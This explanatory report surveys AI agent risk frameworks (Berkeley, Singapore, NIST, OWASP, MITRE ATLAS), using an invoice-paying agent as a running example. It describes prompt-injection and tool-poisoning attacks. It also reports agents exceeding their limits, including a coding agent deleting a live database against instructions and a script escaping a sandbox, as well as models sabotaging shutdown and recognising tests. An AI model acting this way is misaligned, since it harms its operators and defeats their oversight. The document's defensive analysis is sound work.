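Security testers first examine the protections outside the model, which work the same way every time, and then the model's own resistance to prompt injection and similar attacks. The manufacturer would first check that its bank refuses any payment above a set limit, whatever the agent requests, and then send the agent invoices with hidden instructions. This order makes sense because a change to the vendor's model may make the injection results out of date but will not affect the bank's limit.

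The paper concedes that methods for measuring emergent behaviour, deception and long-term harm are underdeveloped. Some models can recognise when they are being tested, which makes good results harder to trust.

### Manage: limits, review and shutdown

The profile's suggested responses differ by type of risk.

| Risk area | Suggested responses |
|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity | Continuous automated checks of the agent's behaviour for emerging bias |
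| Privacy | Access only to the data a task needs; encrypted logs with limited content and a maximum retention period |
| Misinformation | Limits on publishing to outside platforms; human approval of external messages; marks that identify AI-generated content |
| Misuse | Minimal access to tools; secure delegation; tasks split up so that one compromised agent can do less; weapons information removed from training data |
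| Human-computer interaction | Human review of high-risk or unusual actions; monitoring for manipulation; limits on human-like features |
| Loss of control | Layered oversight; isolation from other systems; checks on an agent's plan before it acts; shutdown procedures |

Different organisations must carry out these responses, because only a developer can remove weapons information from training data and only the manufacturer can decide who approves the agent's emails to suppliers.

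Loss of control gets the most extensive guidance. Under this guidance, automated monitoring handles routine actions, people review anomalies and high-stakes decisions, and a senior committee handles the most critical cases. Where stakes are lower, a second AI system, called a guardian agent, may do the first round of monitoring. If people can't see enough of an agent's reasoning to judge it, the recommendation is to treat the agent as untrusted and strictly limit what it can do. This assumes that the agent could undermine its overseers, not that it is malicious.

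Shutdown can be automatic, for example when an agent enters a system outside its authorised scope. It can also be partial. The manufacturer could, for instance, cut off the payment tool but still let the agent read invoices. Manual shutdown is the last resort, and the organisation should find the cause and decide on repairs before restarting the agent.

The authors acknowledge that managing agents takes more resources than managing general-purpose AI, and that competition may lead some companies to spend too little on it. At the manufacturer, the finance director would have to serve as the senior committee.

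### Are the recommended controls strong enough?

Stanford Law School's article calls the Berkeley profile the most comprehensive public framework for managing the risks of agents, but argues that the profile's controls rely on conditions that agents disrupt. Its criticisms deserve attention even though it cites no tests showing that the 48 controls its author proposes instead work better.

The best objection concerns timing. An agent can search, retrieve data and delegate a subtask within a single run, so it may make the important decisions before a checkpoint interrupts it. The article would have a person authorise specified sensitive actions in advance. A checkpoint after 500 tool calls would not help the manufacturer if the third call sent money to a criminal. This objection applies to thresholds based on time or volume, but the profile also recommends human review of high-risk actions,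 approval of external messages and checks on plans before agents carry them out.

The article is also sceptical about shutdown. Madkour and colleagues cite evidence of models sabotaging shutdown mechanisms in 79 out of 100 tests and recommend safeguards against this, but the article objects that they don't explain how a shutdown mechanism would stop an agent that works around it. An agent could do this without any wish to survive, because being switched off is an obstacle to almost any goal. Putting the switch beyond the agent's reach is part of the answer. For instance, the manufacturer's bank can cancel the agent's payment credentials without the agent's cooperation. Delegation is harder to deal with, because stopping one agent does not stop the others to which it has already given tasks and access.

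The last criticism, that fixed permissions don't suit agents whose scope changes as they work, is less convincing. Permissions are useful because the agent cannot change them. If the payables agent tries to use the payroll system halfway through a task, its permissions should block it. The article's remedy is to check every action against approved boundaries as it happens, which also requires somebody to approve the boundaries first.

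### Singapore: the deployer answers for the agent

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) developed the Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, which builds on the country's 2020 model framework for AI. The minister for digital development and information, Josephine Teo, announced the new framework at the World Economic Forum in Davos on 22 January, according to her ministry's release, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (MDDI, 2026). *Singapore governance framework for agentic AI launched* (2026), by the law firm Baker McKenzie, describes it as the world's first governance framework specifically for agents and lists its four dimensions: assessing and limiting risks at the outset, making people meaningfully accountable, putting technical controls and processes in place, and enabling end users to act responsibly.

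The framework is for organisations that deploy agents in Singapore. Following it is voluntary, but Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* stresses that organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do. The framework applies equally to agents that organisations build and those they buy. The Berkeley profile, by contrast, sets out separate tasks for each party in the supply chain.

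| Party | Berkeley profile | Singapore's framework |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Builds in defences for planning, reasoning and tool use | Covered if it also deploys agents in Singapore |
| Vendor | Discloses risks in the agent's workflow and assesses its security | Covered if it also deploys agents in Singapore |
| Deployer | Puts agent-specific safeguards in purchase contracts and asks for the agent's autonomy level | Main audience; legally accountable for agents it built or bought |
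| End user | Gives clear objectives, reads approval requests and helps to improve oversight | Acts responsibly, with the deployer's help |

If the manufacturer operated in Singapore, it could not excuse a wrong payment on the grounds that a vendor had built the agent, so a wronged supplier would know where to complain. But the manufacturer can't inspect or repair the model, and depends on what the vendor is willing to disclose. The Berkeley division assigns each task to a party that can do it, but several parties can blame one another after a loss. Madkour and colleagues acknowledge that complex agent systems make it harder to attribute actions and liability.

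The Berkeley profile makes reading approval requests one of the user's jobs, but this is of little use to the clerk while the payables agent makes no such requests. Singapore's wording emphasizes enabling users, which suggests that the manufacturer should first give the clerk the means to catch a bad payment.

### NIST's plans

On 17 February 2026, NIST launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative, which FDD's *Eyeing China's Growth, NIST Launches New Standards Initiative for AI Agents* (2026) presents as part of an American effort to lead in the technology. ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) describes a three-part programme of work. NIST would help industry develop standards for agents and support US leadership in international standards bodies. It would encourage open-source protocols, the shared rules agents use to communicate with other software, and advance research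 on agent security and identity. Research results and guidelines were to follow.

At that stage, organisations could contribute to the standards but had little guidance to apply. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) listed three deadlines for contributions: 9 March for replies to NIST's questions on agent security, 20 March for submissions to listening sessions on barriers to AI adoption, and 2 April for comments on a paper about agent identity. Pillsbury advised institutions to take part early, before the resulting standards influence purchasing requirements and supervisors' decisions. Large firms with specialist lawyers can follow that advice more easily than a parts manufacturer.

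The April concept note for a critical-infrastructure profile is also only a plan. A power company could learn what NIST intends to cover from it, but would still need the 2023 framework or the Berkeley profile to manage an agent.

NIST's work on incidents is further along. It held a workshop on 14 May that more than 400 people attended. Raunak and Cihon's slides for the workshop, *AI Incident Management* (2026), cite the White House's AI Action Plan, which calls for the government to promote the inclusion of AI in existing incident-response practice. Another set of slides, NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), distinguishes information sharing from incident reporting. Information sharing is a continuing exchange of safety knowledge among developers, researchers, governments and civil society. Incident reporting is a formal notification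 to a designated authority about a particular event.

The workshop report, Internal Report (IR) 8621, came out in November and collects participants' views on current practice, gaps in preparedness and the roles of different organisations. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), the bulletin announcing it, lists future work that includes updating SP 800-61, the institute's guide to responding to cybersecurity incidents, and exploring new resources for model developers. Some of what developers lacked had become available two weeks before the report came out.

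### Ten practices for agents that exceed their instructions

*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026) is voluntary guidance that the three US federal agencies published in October. It is meant for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision. The agencies say only that the practices "may also apply" to deployers. According to Hale's *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* (2026), the guidance especially concerns models before deployment and models with reduced safeguards.

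The document defines a "control incident" as an agent taking significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. These can be explicit or implicit, and are meant to set the scope of the task or keep people in charge. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker directed the action. If hidden text in an invoice makes the payables agent redirect a payment, the agencies treat the agent as instructed, so the attack is not primarily a control incident. If the agent, unasked, raises its own payment limit to clear a backlog, that is a control incident. A near-miss stops short of a control incident but carries a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

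This definition partly addresses the complaint that Anthropic and Microsoft made to NIST about existing incident definitions. Cybersecurity incidents target an information system, whereas the AI system is the source of a control incident, and the harm may have nothing to do with computer security. The agencies mention unauthorised financial transactions and unauthorised operation of physical machinery.

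However, the definition measures an agent's conduct against limits the operator set, so a careless operator with few rules may have fewer incidents to record. In the Australian gym case, the assistant broke the gym's booking rules, but its user had not forbidden this, so whether it counts depends on how broadly one reads "implicit" policies. If an agent misreads a correct invoice and pays the wrong account, that probably doesn't count, since the agent was trying to do its assigned job.

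The ten practices fall into five stages.

| Stage | Practices |
|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Technical controls; 2. readiness of the organisation and its staff |
| Detect | 3. Monitoring for unexpected activity; 4. checking and securing the monitors |
| Respond | 5. Collecting and analysing evidence; 6. limiting and stopping unwanted activity |
| Recover | 7. Verifying and strengthening containment before the agent resumes work |
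| Report | 8. Coordinating with affected parties; 9. notifying government; 10. sharing information publicly |

Most of the preparation is ordinary good security. Organisations limit what an agent can reach, state the bounds of its task in writing, make sure they can stop it quickly, and rehearse. Less ordinarily, the agencies advise organisations to expect that agents will frequently find and exploit weaknesses in the systems around them. A company that uses a modest agent for invoices may not need to assume this, but it could still rehearse and put the bounds of the task in writing.

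There is not yet a common scale for rating the severity of incidents and near-misses. The agencies advise each organisation to establish its own scoring, and list severity scores among the areas for future work. Two laboratories could therefore rate the same event quite differently, which would make their reports hard to compare.

### Affected third parties

An agent that exceeds its instructions can harm people who never agreed to its use. In an opinion piece, *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, Parnes (2026) objects that the NIST document leaves victims "dangerously exposed". Parnes co-founded Mitiga, which sells incident detection and response for cloud systems and would gain if potential victims spent more on their own defences.

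The agencies' practice 8 concerns coordination with third parties. In the preparation stage, organisations also set up channels for affected outsiders to report incidents. Practice 9 involves the government, and practice 10 involves the public.

But all these steps depend on the organisation whose agent caused the harm. The practices are voluntary, so they give victims no right to be notified. The organisation also has to find out whom its agent harmed. Victims can use a reporting channel only if they know whose agent it was, and an intruding agent may look like any other hacker in their logs. The Berkeley paper suggests identifiers that link an agent to a real person or company. These would help if an agent that has escaped its limits still carries its identifier.

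A company whose systems an agent has broken into can follow ordinary guidance on cybersecurity incidents, including SP 800-61. Someone who loses money or a place on a waiting list because of an agent has less guidance. Parnes's objection holds on this point, because the October practices are for those who run agents. NIST's summary of its future work mentions clarifying responsibilities among model developers, deployers and users, but doesn't mention anyone else.

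A deployer can act on this without waiting for NIST. At the manufacturer, an unpaid supplier would naturally complain to the accounts mailbox, which the payables agent reads, so suppliers need another address or a phone number that reaches a person.

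## What does OWASP's agentic guidance cover, and who is it for?

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) publishes the kind of threat list for agents that NIST's framework leaves out. OWASP is an online community, led by a non-profit foundation, whose volunteers write free security guidance for people who build and protect software. Microsoft's *Addressing the OWASP Top 10 Risks in Agentic AI* describes OWASP's Top 10 lists as a common baseline in security programmes.

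OWASP's first Top 10 for generative AI, in 2023, covered applications built on large language models (LLMs). A newer OWASP group, the Agentic Security Initiative, works on agents. The OWASP GenAI Security Project's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications for 2026*, released on 9 December 2025, lists the group's ten risks, coded ASI01 to ASI10.

### How OWASP made the list

The OWASP GenAI Security Project (2025) announced that the list took more than a year of work and had over 100 contributors, including researchers, companies that use agents and companies that sell AI or security products. *Agentic Security*, a presentation by one of the list's leaders (Sotiropoulos, 2026), names a core team of nine. The public consultation included NIST, JPMorgan, Airbus and the pest-control company Rentokil. A review board of eleven experts, one from NIST and two from the Alan Turing Institute, provided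 further oversight.

Sotiropoulos says the method combines real incidents with experts' views. Neither the presentation nor the announcement gives a formula for ordering the entries, so the order is best read as the contributors' collective opinion.

*OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) links six of its ten entries to a named case and says that these are "not theoretical risks". The case behind ASI10 supports that claim. In July 2025, a coding agent on the Replit platform reportedly deleted a live database, although its user had told it to change nothing. The case behind ASI01, the EchoLeak exploit against Microsoft Copilot, is weaker evidence. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue of 487 publicly reported events, classifies EchoLeak as a demonstration because nobody documented harm to a customer.

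### The ten entries

| Code | Risk | How the harm comes about | Main countermeasure |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASI01 | Agent goal hijack | An attacker's text, planted in an email or document, redirects the agent's plan | Filters on incoming text; signed goals that such text cannot replace |
| ASI02 | Tool misuse and exploitation | The agent uses a permitted tool harmfully, because of an attacker or an ambiguous instruction | Narrow limits on each tool; approval of individual actions |
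| ASI03 | Identity and privilege abuse | Someone exploits access that the agent has inherited or borrowed | Credentials that work for one workflow only; repeated permission checks |
| ASI04 | Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities | A third party's tool, plugin, model or agent contains something malicious | Signed components in fixed versions; isolation of outside tools |
| ASI05 | Unexpected code execution | The agent writes or fetches harmful code and runs it | A sandbox, from which code cannot reach other systems |
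| ASI06 | Memory and context poisoning | False entries in the agent's notes or reference material distort later decisions | Checks before anything enters memory; separate memories |
| ASI07 | Insecure inter-agent communication | An attacker forges, alters or intercepts messages between agents | Signed messages; agents that verify each other's identity |
| ASI08 | Cascading failures | One fault spreads through connected agents and workflows | Rate limits; separation between groups of agents |
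| ASI09 | Human–agent trust exploitation | A person approves something harmful because the agent sounds convincing | Logs that record where information came from |
| ASI10 | Rogue agents | An agent drifts from its purpose, or an attacker takes it over | Monitoring for unusual behaviour, as for a disloyal employee |

Sotiropoulos presents the countermeasures as one set for all ten risks. Most of them clearly match a particular risk, but none specifically addresses ASI09, though logs come closest to doing so.

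Aikido, a security vendor, highlights the principle of "least agency", which OWASP introduces with the list. An agent should get only as much autonomy as a safe, limited task requires. Security engineers have long applied the related principle of least privilege, which restricts what a program can access, but least agency also restricts what it can decide alone. For example, the payables agent needs some access to the company's bank, but it could prepare each payment and leave the clerk to release it.

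### Goal hijack in detail

Goal hijack happens when prompt injection succeeds against an agent. The model receives both its owner's goal and the contents of an email as text, so it may treat a sentence in the email as part of the goal.

Sotiropoulos explains this with a variant of EchoLeak, in which the attacker's email contains a hidden request to reply with the full conversation and earlier attachments. When an employee later asks the assistant to summarise the thread, it sends the contents out of the company instead. The assistant uses the employee's permissions, so the action passes access controls as that of an authorised user. The employee never has to click on the malicious email, but as Kumar and colleagues point out, the original exploit depended on the user starting an interaction with Copilot.

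A hijack can also be less obvious. Giskard (2025) describes a calendar invitation with a "quiet mode" instruction that makes an agent favour whatever is easiest to approve. Each approval complies with company policy, so software that checks for forbidden actions does not flag the approvals.

One of Sotiropoulos's countermeasures is to sign the owner's goal cryptographically. An attacker cannot forge the signature, so software outside the model can distinguish the goal from a sentence in an email. Another is an "intent firewall", which filters incoming instructions. For attacks like EchoLeak, Sotiropoulos also recommends monitoring and separation of duties, so that no single person or program can complete a sensitive task alone.

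Separation of duties would help the manufacturer more than a filter. Suppliers legitimately write to the accounts mailbox when their bank details change, and a forged notice may look exactly like a real one, with no hidden text. If the agent can only record the requested change, and the clerk has to phone the supplier on a number already on file before it takes effect, the company loses only the time spent on the call.

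### Identity and privilege abuse in detail

When an employee logs in to a system, their account identifies them and sets what they may do. But agents often lack a distinct identity that a company can manage, according to Snyk's training page *Identity and privilege abuse*. They act with authority that a user or organisation has delegated to them, and can end up with more of it than anyone intended.

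In Sotiropoulos's example, a programming assistant holds a powerful GitHub access token, a kind of digital key to the code-hosting service. It hands part of a task to a coordinating agent and accidentally passes on the token too. The coordinating agent should have had few privileges, but it can now do anything the token allows. An attacker sends the agent a crafted request, and the agent deletes a private code repository or makes it public. Security engineers call such a program a "confused deputy" because it uses its own authority on behalf of someone who has none.

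Two of the countermeasures would stop this attack at different points. A token that works only within the workflow the company issued it for is useless to the coordinating agent. If GitHub also checks permissions at every action instead of only at login, it can refuse the deletion even when the token is valid.

Suppose the vendor set up the payables agent with the finance director's own bank login because that was quickest. The agent could then do everything the director can do, perhaps including raising its own payment limit. The bank's records would also attribute every payment to the director, so it would be hard to tell afterwards who had done what. Giskard calls this kind of problem an "attribution gap". The manufacturer should ask the bank for a separate login with a low daily limit and no right to change it. The problem is harder between companies because the available models for agents'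 identity and trust are, according to Sotiropoulos, "emerging but immature".

### The other entries in practice

One of Sotiropoulos's examples could happen in the manufacturer's accounts department. A false entry in an assistant's memory (ASI06) influences its check of a supplier payment. The assistant reports that the payment is safe because it has verified the policy requirements, and the finance employee believes it and approves a fraudulent payment (ASI09).

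This example bears on the obvious fix for the payables agent, which is to have the clerk approve payments before they go out. Approval helps only if the clerk can see the original invoice and the supplier's bank record, not just the agent's summary. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) describes two further weaknesses of approval screens. A harmless label such as "Update customer record" can hide a direct change to a live database, and people who receive too many requests start approving them without looking. The clerk might do better reviewing ten unusual payments a week than all 400.

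In tool misuse (ASI02), an attacker can cause harm through tools the agent is already allowed to use, without stealing access. Sotiropoulos describes a tool that accepts commands in ordinary language, such as a request to clean out old items. An attacker's input leads the agent to treat valid records as old and delete them. The agent then emails a summary and the affected data to an outsider.

Several other examples involve software that programmers use. Auto-GPT, an early open-source agent, visited a web page with instructions to download and run a script (ASI05). It followed them, and the script escaped the agent's isolated environment. Output from a GitHub connection could include suggested next steps, which an agent then carries out with its own credentials (ASI04). The payables agent does not write programs, but its connections to the bank and the mailbox also come from other firms.

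The entries on groups of agents, ASI07 and ASI08, hardly concern the manufacturer yet. In Sotiropoulos's example of a cascade, a security agent mistakes ordinary network traffic for an attack. Other agents accept the alert and shut down parts of the company's network, causing an outage. The manufacturer would face similar problems if it let the payables agent negotiate with its suppliers' agents.

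### The longer catalogue and MAESTRO

The Top 10 builds on *Agentic AI Threats and Mitigations*, a longer catalogue that OWASP first published in February 2025. Version 1.0 has fifteen threats, numbered T1 to T15, according to *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026). *SingGuard-NSFA* (2026) counts seventeen, probably because it uses version 1.1, a minor update that OWASP released with the Top 10 to align the two documents.

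Some threats in the catalogue correspond closely to one entry in the Top 10, as memory poisoning (T1) does to ASI06, while others share an entry. Galileo's *OWASP ASI02* matches ASI02 with three threats: tool misuse, abuse of the protocols that agents use to communicate, and resource overload. Resource overload includes an agent that gets stuck in a loop and runs up a large bill. Someone worried about runaway costs would find resource overload listed by name in the catalogue, but could easily miss it in the Top 10.

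Briefly's *OWASP Flags Tool Misuse as Critical Threat for Agentic AI* notes that most of the fifteen threats also affect chatbots and other LLM applications. This makes the list less novel, but the same weakness can do more damage in an agent.

Neither list gives a method for finding the threats in a particular system. In April 2025, OWASP published a guide to doing this for systems with several agents. It uses threat modelling, in which people draw a system's parts and connections and work out what could go wrong at each. The guide combines OWASP's catalogue with MAESTRO (Multi-Agent Environment, Security, Threat, Risk, and Outcome), a method that divides an agent system into seven layers. The security researcher Ken Huang developed MAESTRO, and the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, published it in February 2025.

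| Layer | In the payables case |
|---|---|
| 1. Foundation models | The language model from the first firm |
| 2. Data operations | Supplier records and the agent's notes |
| 3. Agent frameworks | The vendor's scaffolding |
| 4. Deployment and infrastructure | The servers on which the agent runs |
| 5. Evaluation and observability | Activity logs and the weekly payment list |
| 6. Security and compliance (across all layers) | Access rules and payment limits |
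| 7. Agent ecosystem | Suppliers, the bank and any agents they use |

The user looks for threats within each layer, then for threats that cross layers. For example, a forged notice enters the payables system from the ecosystem, becomes a false entry in the data layer, and later leads the scaffolding to request a payment. This can happen without an obvious failure in any single layer. The user then estimates how likely and how harmful each threat is, chooses countermeasures, and repeats the exercise when the system changes.

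Nguyen and colleagues compared 16 frameworks and found that OWASP's agentic documents had the highest overall coverage of threats to multi-agent systems, at 65.3%. OWASP can't deal fully with two-thirds of the threats, though, because they also found that no framework covered a majority of any single category. They used generative AI to draw up the list of threats and scored the frameworks themselves, so OWASP's lead is more informative than the percentage.

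### The Top 10 for LLM applications

An agent contains a language model, so its builders need OWASP's list for LLM applications as well. The two lists overlap. The LLM list already included "excessive agency", meaning that a system has more power or independence than it needs, but Sotiropoulos and colleagues thought agents required deeper treatment.

The OWASP GenAI Security Project's *OWASP GenAI LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) appeared on 3 August. SC Media reported the new order.

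| 2026 | Risk | Meaning | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompt injection | An attacker's text controls the model | 1 |
| 2 | Sensitive information disclosure | The application reveals private or secret data | 2 |
| 3 | Excessive agency | The application can do too much, or do it too independently | 6 |
| 4 | Supply chain | Models, data or software from others contain faults | 3 |
| 5 | Data and model poisoning | Manipulated data plants errors or backdoors | 4 |
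| 6 | Unbounded consumption | Use of the model exhausts computing power or budgets | 10 |
| 7 | Misinformation | False but credible output misleads people | 9 |
| 8 | Hidden context exposure | Users can extract background instructions or data | 7, as "system prompt leakage" |
| 9 | Vector and embedding weaknesses | The search system that supplies documents to the model has flaws | 8 |
| 10 | Improper output handling | Other software trusts the model's output without checking it | 5 |

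According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), OWASP still bases its ranking on a community vote, but this edition is the first for which it also analysed real incidents (7,714 of them). The vote and the incident data did not always match. For example, Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that prompt injection kept first place despite relatively few recorded incidents.

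Experts may overrate prompt injection because it is famous, or incident records may undercount it, since a company that discovers a wrong payment may never find the hidden instruction that caused it. Excessive agency has firmer support. Michael Bargury of Zenity named it as the risk on which experts and incident data agree most clearly, in a statement that the OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026) published in September. Zenity sells security for agents, but the manufacturer can act on this finding without buying anything, by reducing what the payables agent is able to do.

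### The Agent Control Standard

OWASP announced in the same September release that it had received a donation of the Agent Control Standard (ACS), a technical specification for enforcing rules while an agent runs. BriefGlance's *Agent Control Standard Unveils Open Framework for AI Agent Governance* dates the standard's launch to 27 May 2026 and names Bargury and Rock Lambros, both of Zenity, among the coordinators.

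The OWASP GenAI Security Project's *Agent Control Standard (ACS)* describes a system of "hooks", which are fixed points in a program's operation where other software can step in, for instance just before an agent uses a tool. The company writes its rules separately from the agent, and software at the hook applies them. The manufacturer might write a rule that blocks any payment to a bank account that changed in the past ten days unless the clerk has confirmed the change. When the agent requests a payment, the software checks the date and blocks the request if necessary. It applies the rule even if a forged email has fooled the agent. The rule should also work if the manufacturer later switches to another agent whose platform supports the standard.

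The specification has three layers: Instrument for enforcing rules, Trace for recording what agents do, and Inspect for keeping a current inventory of their components. Pillar Security, a contributor, says version 0.1.0 has a small mandatory core with optional additions. A vendor could therefore support the standard without offering everything a customer expects, so the manufacturer should ask which parts its vendor has implemented. It should also ask which ACS the vendor means, because Microsoft's separate Agent Control Specification has the same abbreviation and a similar purpose.

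### Limits of a top-ten list

A risk's place on the list does not show how serious it is for a particular organisation. Sotiropoulos's presentation suggests different priorities for eight kinds of agent. For an assistant inside office software, the priorities are goal hijack (ASI01), memory and context poisoning (ASI06) and human-agent trust exploitation (ASI09). For networks of agents from different organisations, insecure communication and cascading failures come first, and goal hijack is not among the priorities.

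The payables agent most resembles what Sotiropoulos calls an enterprise integrated agent, which a software company provides and which can access the customer's data. Sotiropoulos rates this kind as low to medium risk, which seems too low for an agent that can send money to strangers. The rating depends mainly on how an agent is built and connected, and much less on what it is allowed to do. OWASP volunteers are also developing the AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) to rate the severity of individual weaknesses. The manufacturer would still have to add its own figures, such as how much the agent can pay out before the clerk's weekly review.

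The entries also overlap. Kumar and colleagues assigned OWASP's codes to the 451 events in their registry that fell within the list's scope. They assigned 964 codes in total, an average of 2.14 per event, and 350 events received more than one. For example, an invoice with hidden instructions that causes a false payment is both a goal hijack and a misuse of tools, and if the instructions end up in the agent's notes, it is memory poisoning too. Overlap does little harm when engineers use the list to look for weaknesses, since they may just notice the same problem twice, but it is a problem for anyone who counts incidents by entry, because one incident can be counted several times. Kumar and colleagues warn against using their counts to rank risks, partly because public reports are not a fair sample of what happens.

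OWASP's descriptions emphasise attackers, but agents also cause harm without them. In the registry, 81 events involved real harm from the actions of a generative AI agent, and 34 of these had no attacker. Many such cases can still fit OWASP's list. Under Kumar and colleagues' rule, a case counts as ASI02 if an agent uses a legitimate tool unsafely within its permissions. The payables agent's misreading of a correct invoice, which fits poorly into NIST's twelve generative AI risks, could therefore count as ASI02. But a team that tests only with malicious emails would not find this error.

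The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025) criticises OWASP's lists for covering only the most prominent risks, giving little detail on how attacks occur, and being hard to turn into controls. Cisco offers its own framework as an alternative, so it has an interest in pointing out gaps. OWASP responds to the first criticism that the Top 10 is meant as a starting point, with more detail in the catalogue and other guides. The Agent Control Standard partly addresses the last criticism by providing a way to enforce rules, but it leaves the company to decide what those rules should be.

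Vendors have considerable influence on OWASP's work. At least six of the eleven people on the review board work for Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Oracle, Cisco or Zenity, all of which sell AI or security products. Companies also use the list in their marketing. Microsoft matches features of Copilot Studio and Agent 365 to the list's entries, and one endorsement in OWASP's announcement recommends the endorser's own product. OWASP points to its open peer review and to reviewers from public bodies. Vendors also see attacks on many customers, which makes their knowledge hard to replace. This doesn't prove that commercial interests changed the list, and several of its countermeasures, such as giving an agent fewer tools, require no purchase. A vendor's claim to "cover" all ten risks deserves more scepticism, because the list includes no test for that.

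### Who can use it directly

OWASP addresses the agentic Top 10 to "builders, defenders, and decision-makers". Builders can use it most directly, because most of the countermeasures are design choices. In the payables case, the software vendor decides how the agent stores its notes, whether outside text can enter them unchecked, and what limits each tool has. OWASP also offers builders code samples and a practice application, FinBot, where they can safely try out attacks.

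Defenders, the people who protect a company's systems, can use the entries to plan tests and decide what to monitor. Rebholz (2025), in *Breakdown of the OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, recommends the 57-page OWASP document to security teams for this kind of planning. A defender at the manufacturer could run these tests, restrict the agent's bank login, and set an alert for changed account numbers. The vendor would be responsible for repairing the agent's memory or adding hooks.

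Decision-makers will find less that they can apply themselves. Like ATLAS, the list leaves it to the organisation to approve launches and decide what losses are acceptable. OWASP has a separate guide to governance and regulation, *The State of Agentic Security and Governance*. The finance director can still turn the entries into questions for the vendor before signing a contract: whose login does the agent use, what happens when it receives an email requesting a change to a bank account, and can the company see what is in the agent's notes?

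## What do MITRE ATLAS and NIST's attack taxonomy record, and who uses them?

MITRE ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for Artificial-Intelligence Systems) is a free public catalogue of the methods attackers use against AI systems. Its entries are narrower than OWASP's ten risks. OWASP has one entry for a hijacked goal, while ATLAS has separate entries for delivering a malicious instruction to an agent, planting it in the agent's memory and delaying its effect. NIST's taxonomy covers many of the same attacks but sorts them by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge.

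### How ATLAS is built

MITRE modelled ATLAS on ATT&CK, its older catalogue of how intruders operate in ordinary computers and networks. According to CyberDefenders' *What Is MITRE ATLAS?*, a guide for security analysts, MITRE and Microsoft started the project in 2020 as the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, and it became ATLAS in 2021.

Both catalogues are matrices. Each column represents a tactic, the attacker's aim at one stage of an attack, and lists techniques for achieving it. Some techniques have sub-techniques. For example, an intruder seeking Persistence, or a lasting foothold, might change an agent's configuration file so that harmful settings survive a restart. ATLAS also includes mitigations, which are ways to prevent or limit attacks, and case studies, which break an attack down into the techniques it used.

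The July 2026 release of MITRE ATLAS lists 16 tactics, of which 14 come from ATT&CK and two are specific to AI (MITRE, 2026). AI Model Access covers an attacker's access to a model, from querying it through a product to knowing its internals in full. AI Attack Staging covers preparation, such as training a copy of the target model to practise on. An attacker targeting the payables agent needs little of either, because anyone can send text to its model by emailing an invoice.

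ATLAS gives the ATT&CK identifiers of the tactics it borrows, so analysts can describe an attack that starts with a stolen password and ends with a manipulated model as one sequence. The two catalogues no longer match exactly. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2026), ATT&CK split its Defense Evasion tactic into Stealth and Defense Impairment in April. The July release of ATLAS still has the single tactic.

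Most of the mitigations are a paragraph or two long. MITRE recommends that a person approve an agent's actions before it takes them, but accepts that approvals take time and should depend on the consequences of the task. A separate auditing agent may help, but a person should make the final decision. For the payables agent, this advice gives stronger support for a phone call before a bank account is changed than for a review of every $90 bill. MITRE leaves the organisation to set the threshold for approval.

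The case studies include exercises, so CyberDefenders' description of them as real attacks on real systems is slightly misleading. In one exercise from 2020, Microsoft's red team attacked an internal model that allocated cloud resources. The team queried the model until it could build a working copy, found inputs that the copy handled wrongly, and used them to make the original approve requests it should have refused. Another case study covers a real attack on Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which learned from its conversations with the public. Users fed it coordinated abuse in 2016, and Microsoft withdrew it within about a day.

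### An entry for agents

AI Agent Tool Poisoning is a typical entry, though longer than most. It appears here in paraphrase.

| Part of the entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Identifier | AML.T0110 |
| Description | An attacker hides harmful content or behaviour in a tool that the agent's owner trusts to do something harmless |
| Applies to | Agentic AI |
| Maturity | Realized |
| Dates | Created 30 March 2026; changed 31 July 2026 |
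| Sub-technique 1 | Definition and Instructions: the harm is in the text that tells the model what the tool does (Demonstrated) |
| Sub-technique 2 | Implementation: the harm is in the tool's program code (Realized) |
| Sub-technique 3 | Runtime Response: the harm is in what the tool sends back to the model (Feasible) |
| Separate technique | AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning (AML.T0099): a sound tool faithfully fetches false or malicious data |

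The sub-techniques call for different defences. A poisoned definition can influence the model even if the agent never uses the tool, because the model may read the descriptions of all its connected tools together. A person reviewing the tool may see only part of that text on screen. Poisoned code can cause harm without influencing the model. MITRE gives the example of an email tool that sends the requested message but secretly copies in an outsider.

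A model that is better at ignoring planted instructions would therefore help against the first kind of attack but not the second. If the payables agent's connection to the bank contained poisoned code, the money could go to the wrong account even if the model requested the right payment. The manufacturer could catch this by comparing the bank's own records with the payments the agent requested.

MITRE has already changed its definition of tool poisoning (AML.T0110). The earlier wording, on MITRE's page *AI Agent Tool Poisoning*, describes attackers who compromise benign tools already built into an agent's environment. The July version also covers tools that were malicious when first published. An incident record that cites AML.T0110 should therefore include the ATLAS release number.

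### What the maturity labels measure

MITRE's *Updates* (2025) introduced the maturity labels with version 5.0.0. A technique is Feasible if it has worked in research, Demonstrated if it has worked in a red-team exercise or on a realistic AI system, and Realized if a threat actor has used it in a real incident. Users can now filter techniques by label on the ATLAS website, so a small security team can start with the Realized ones.

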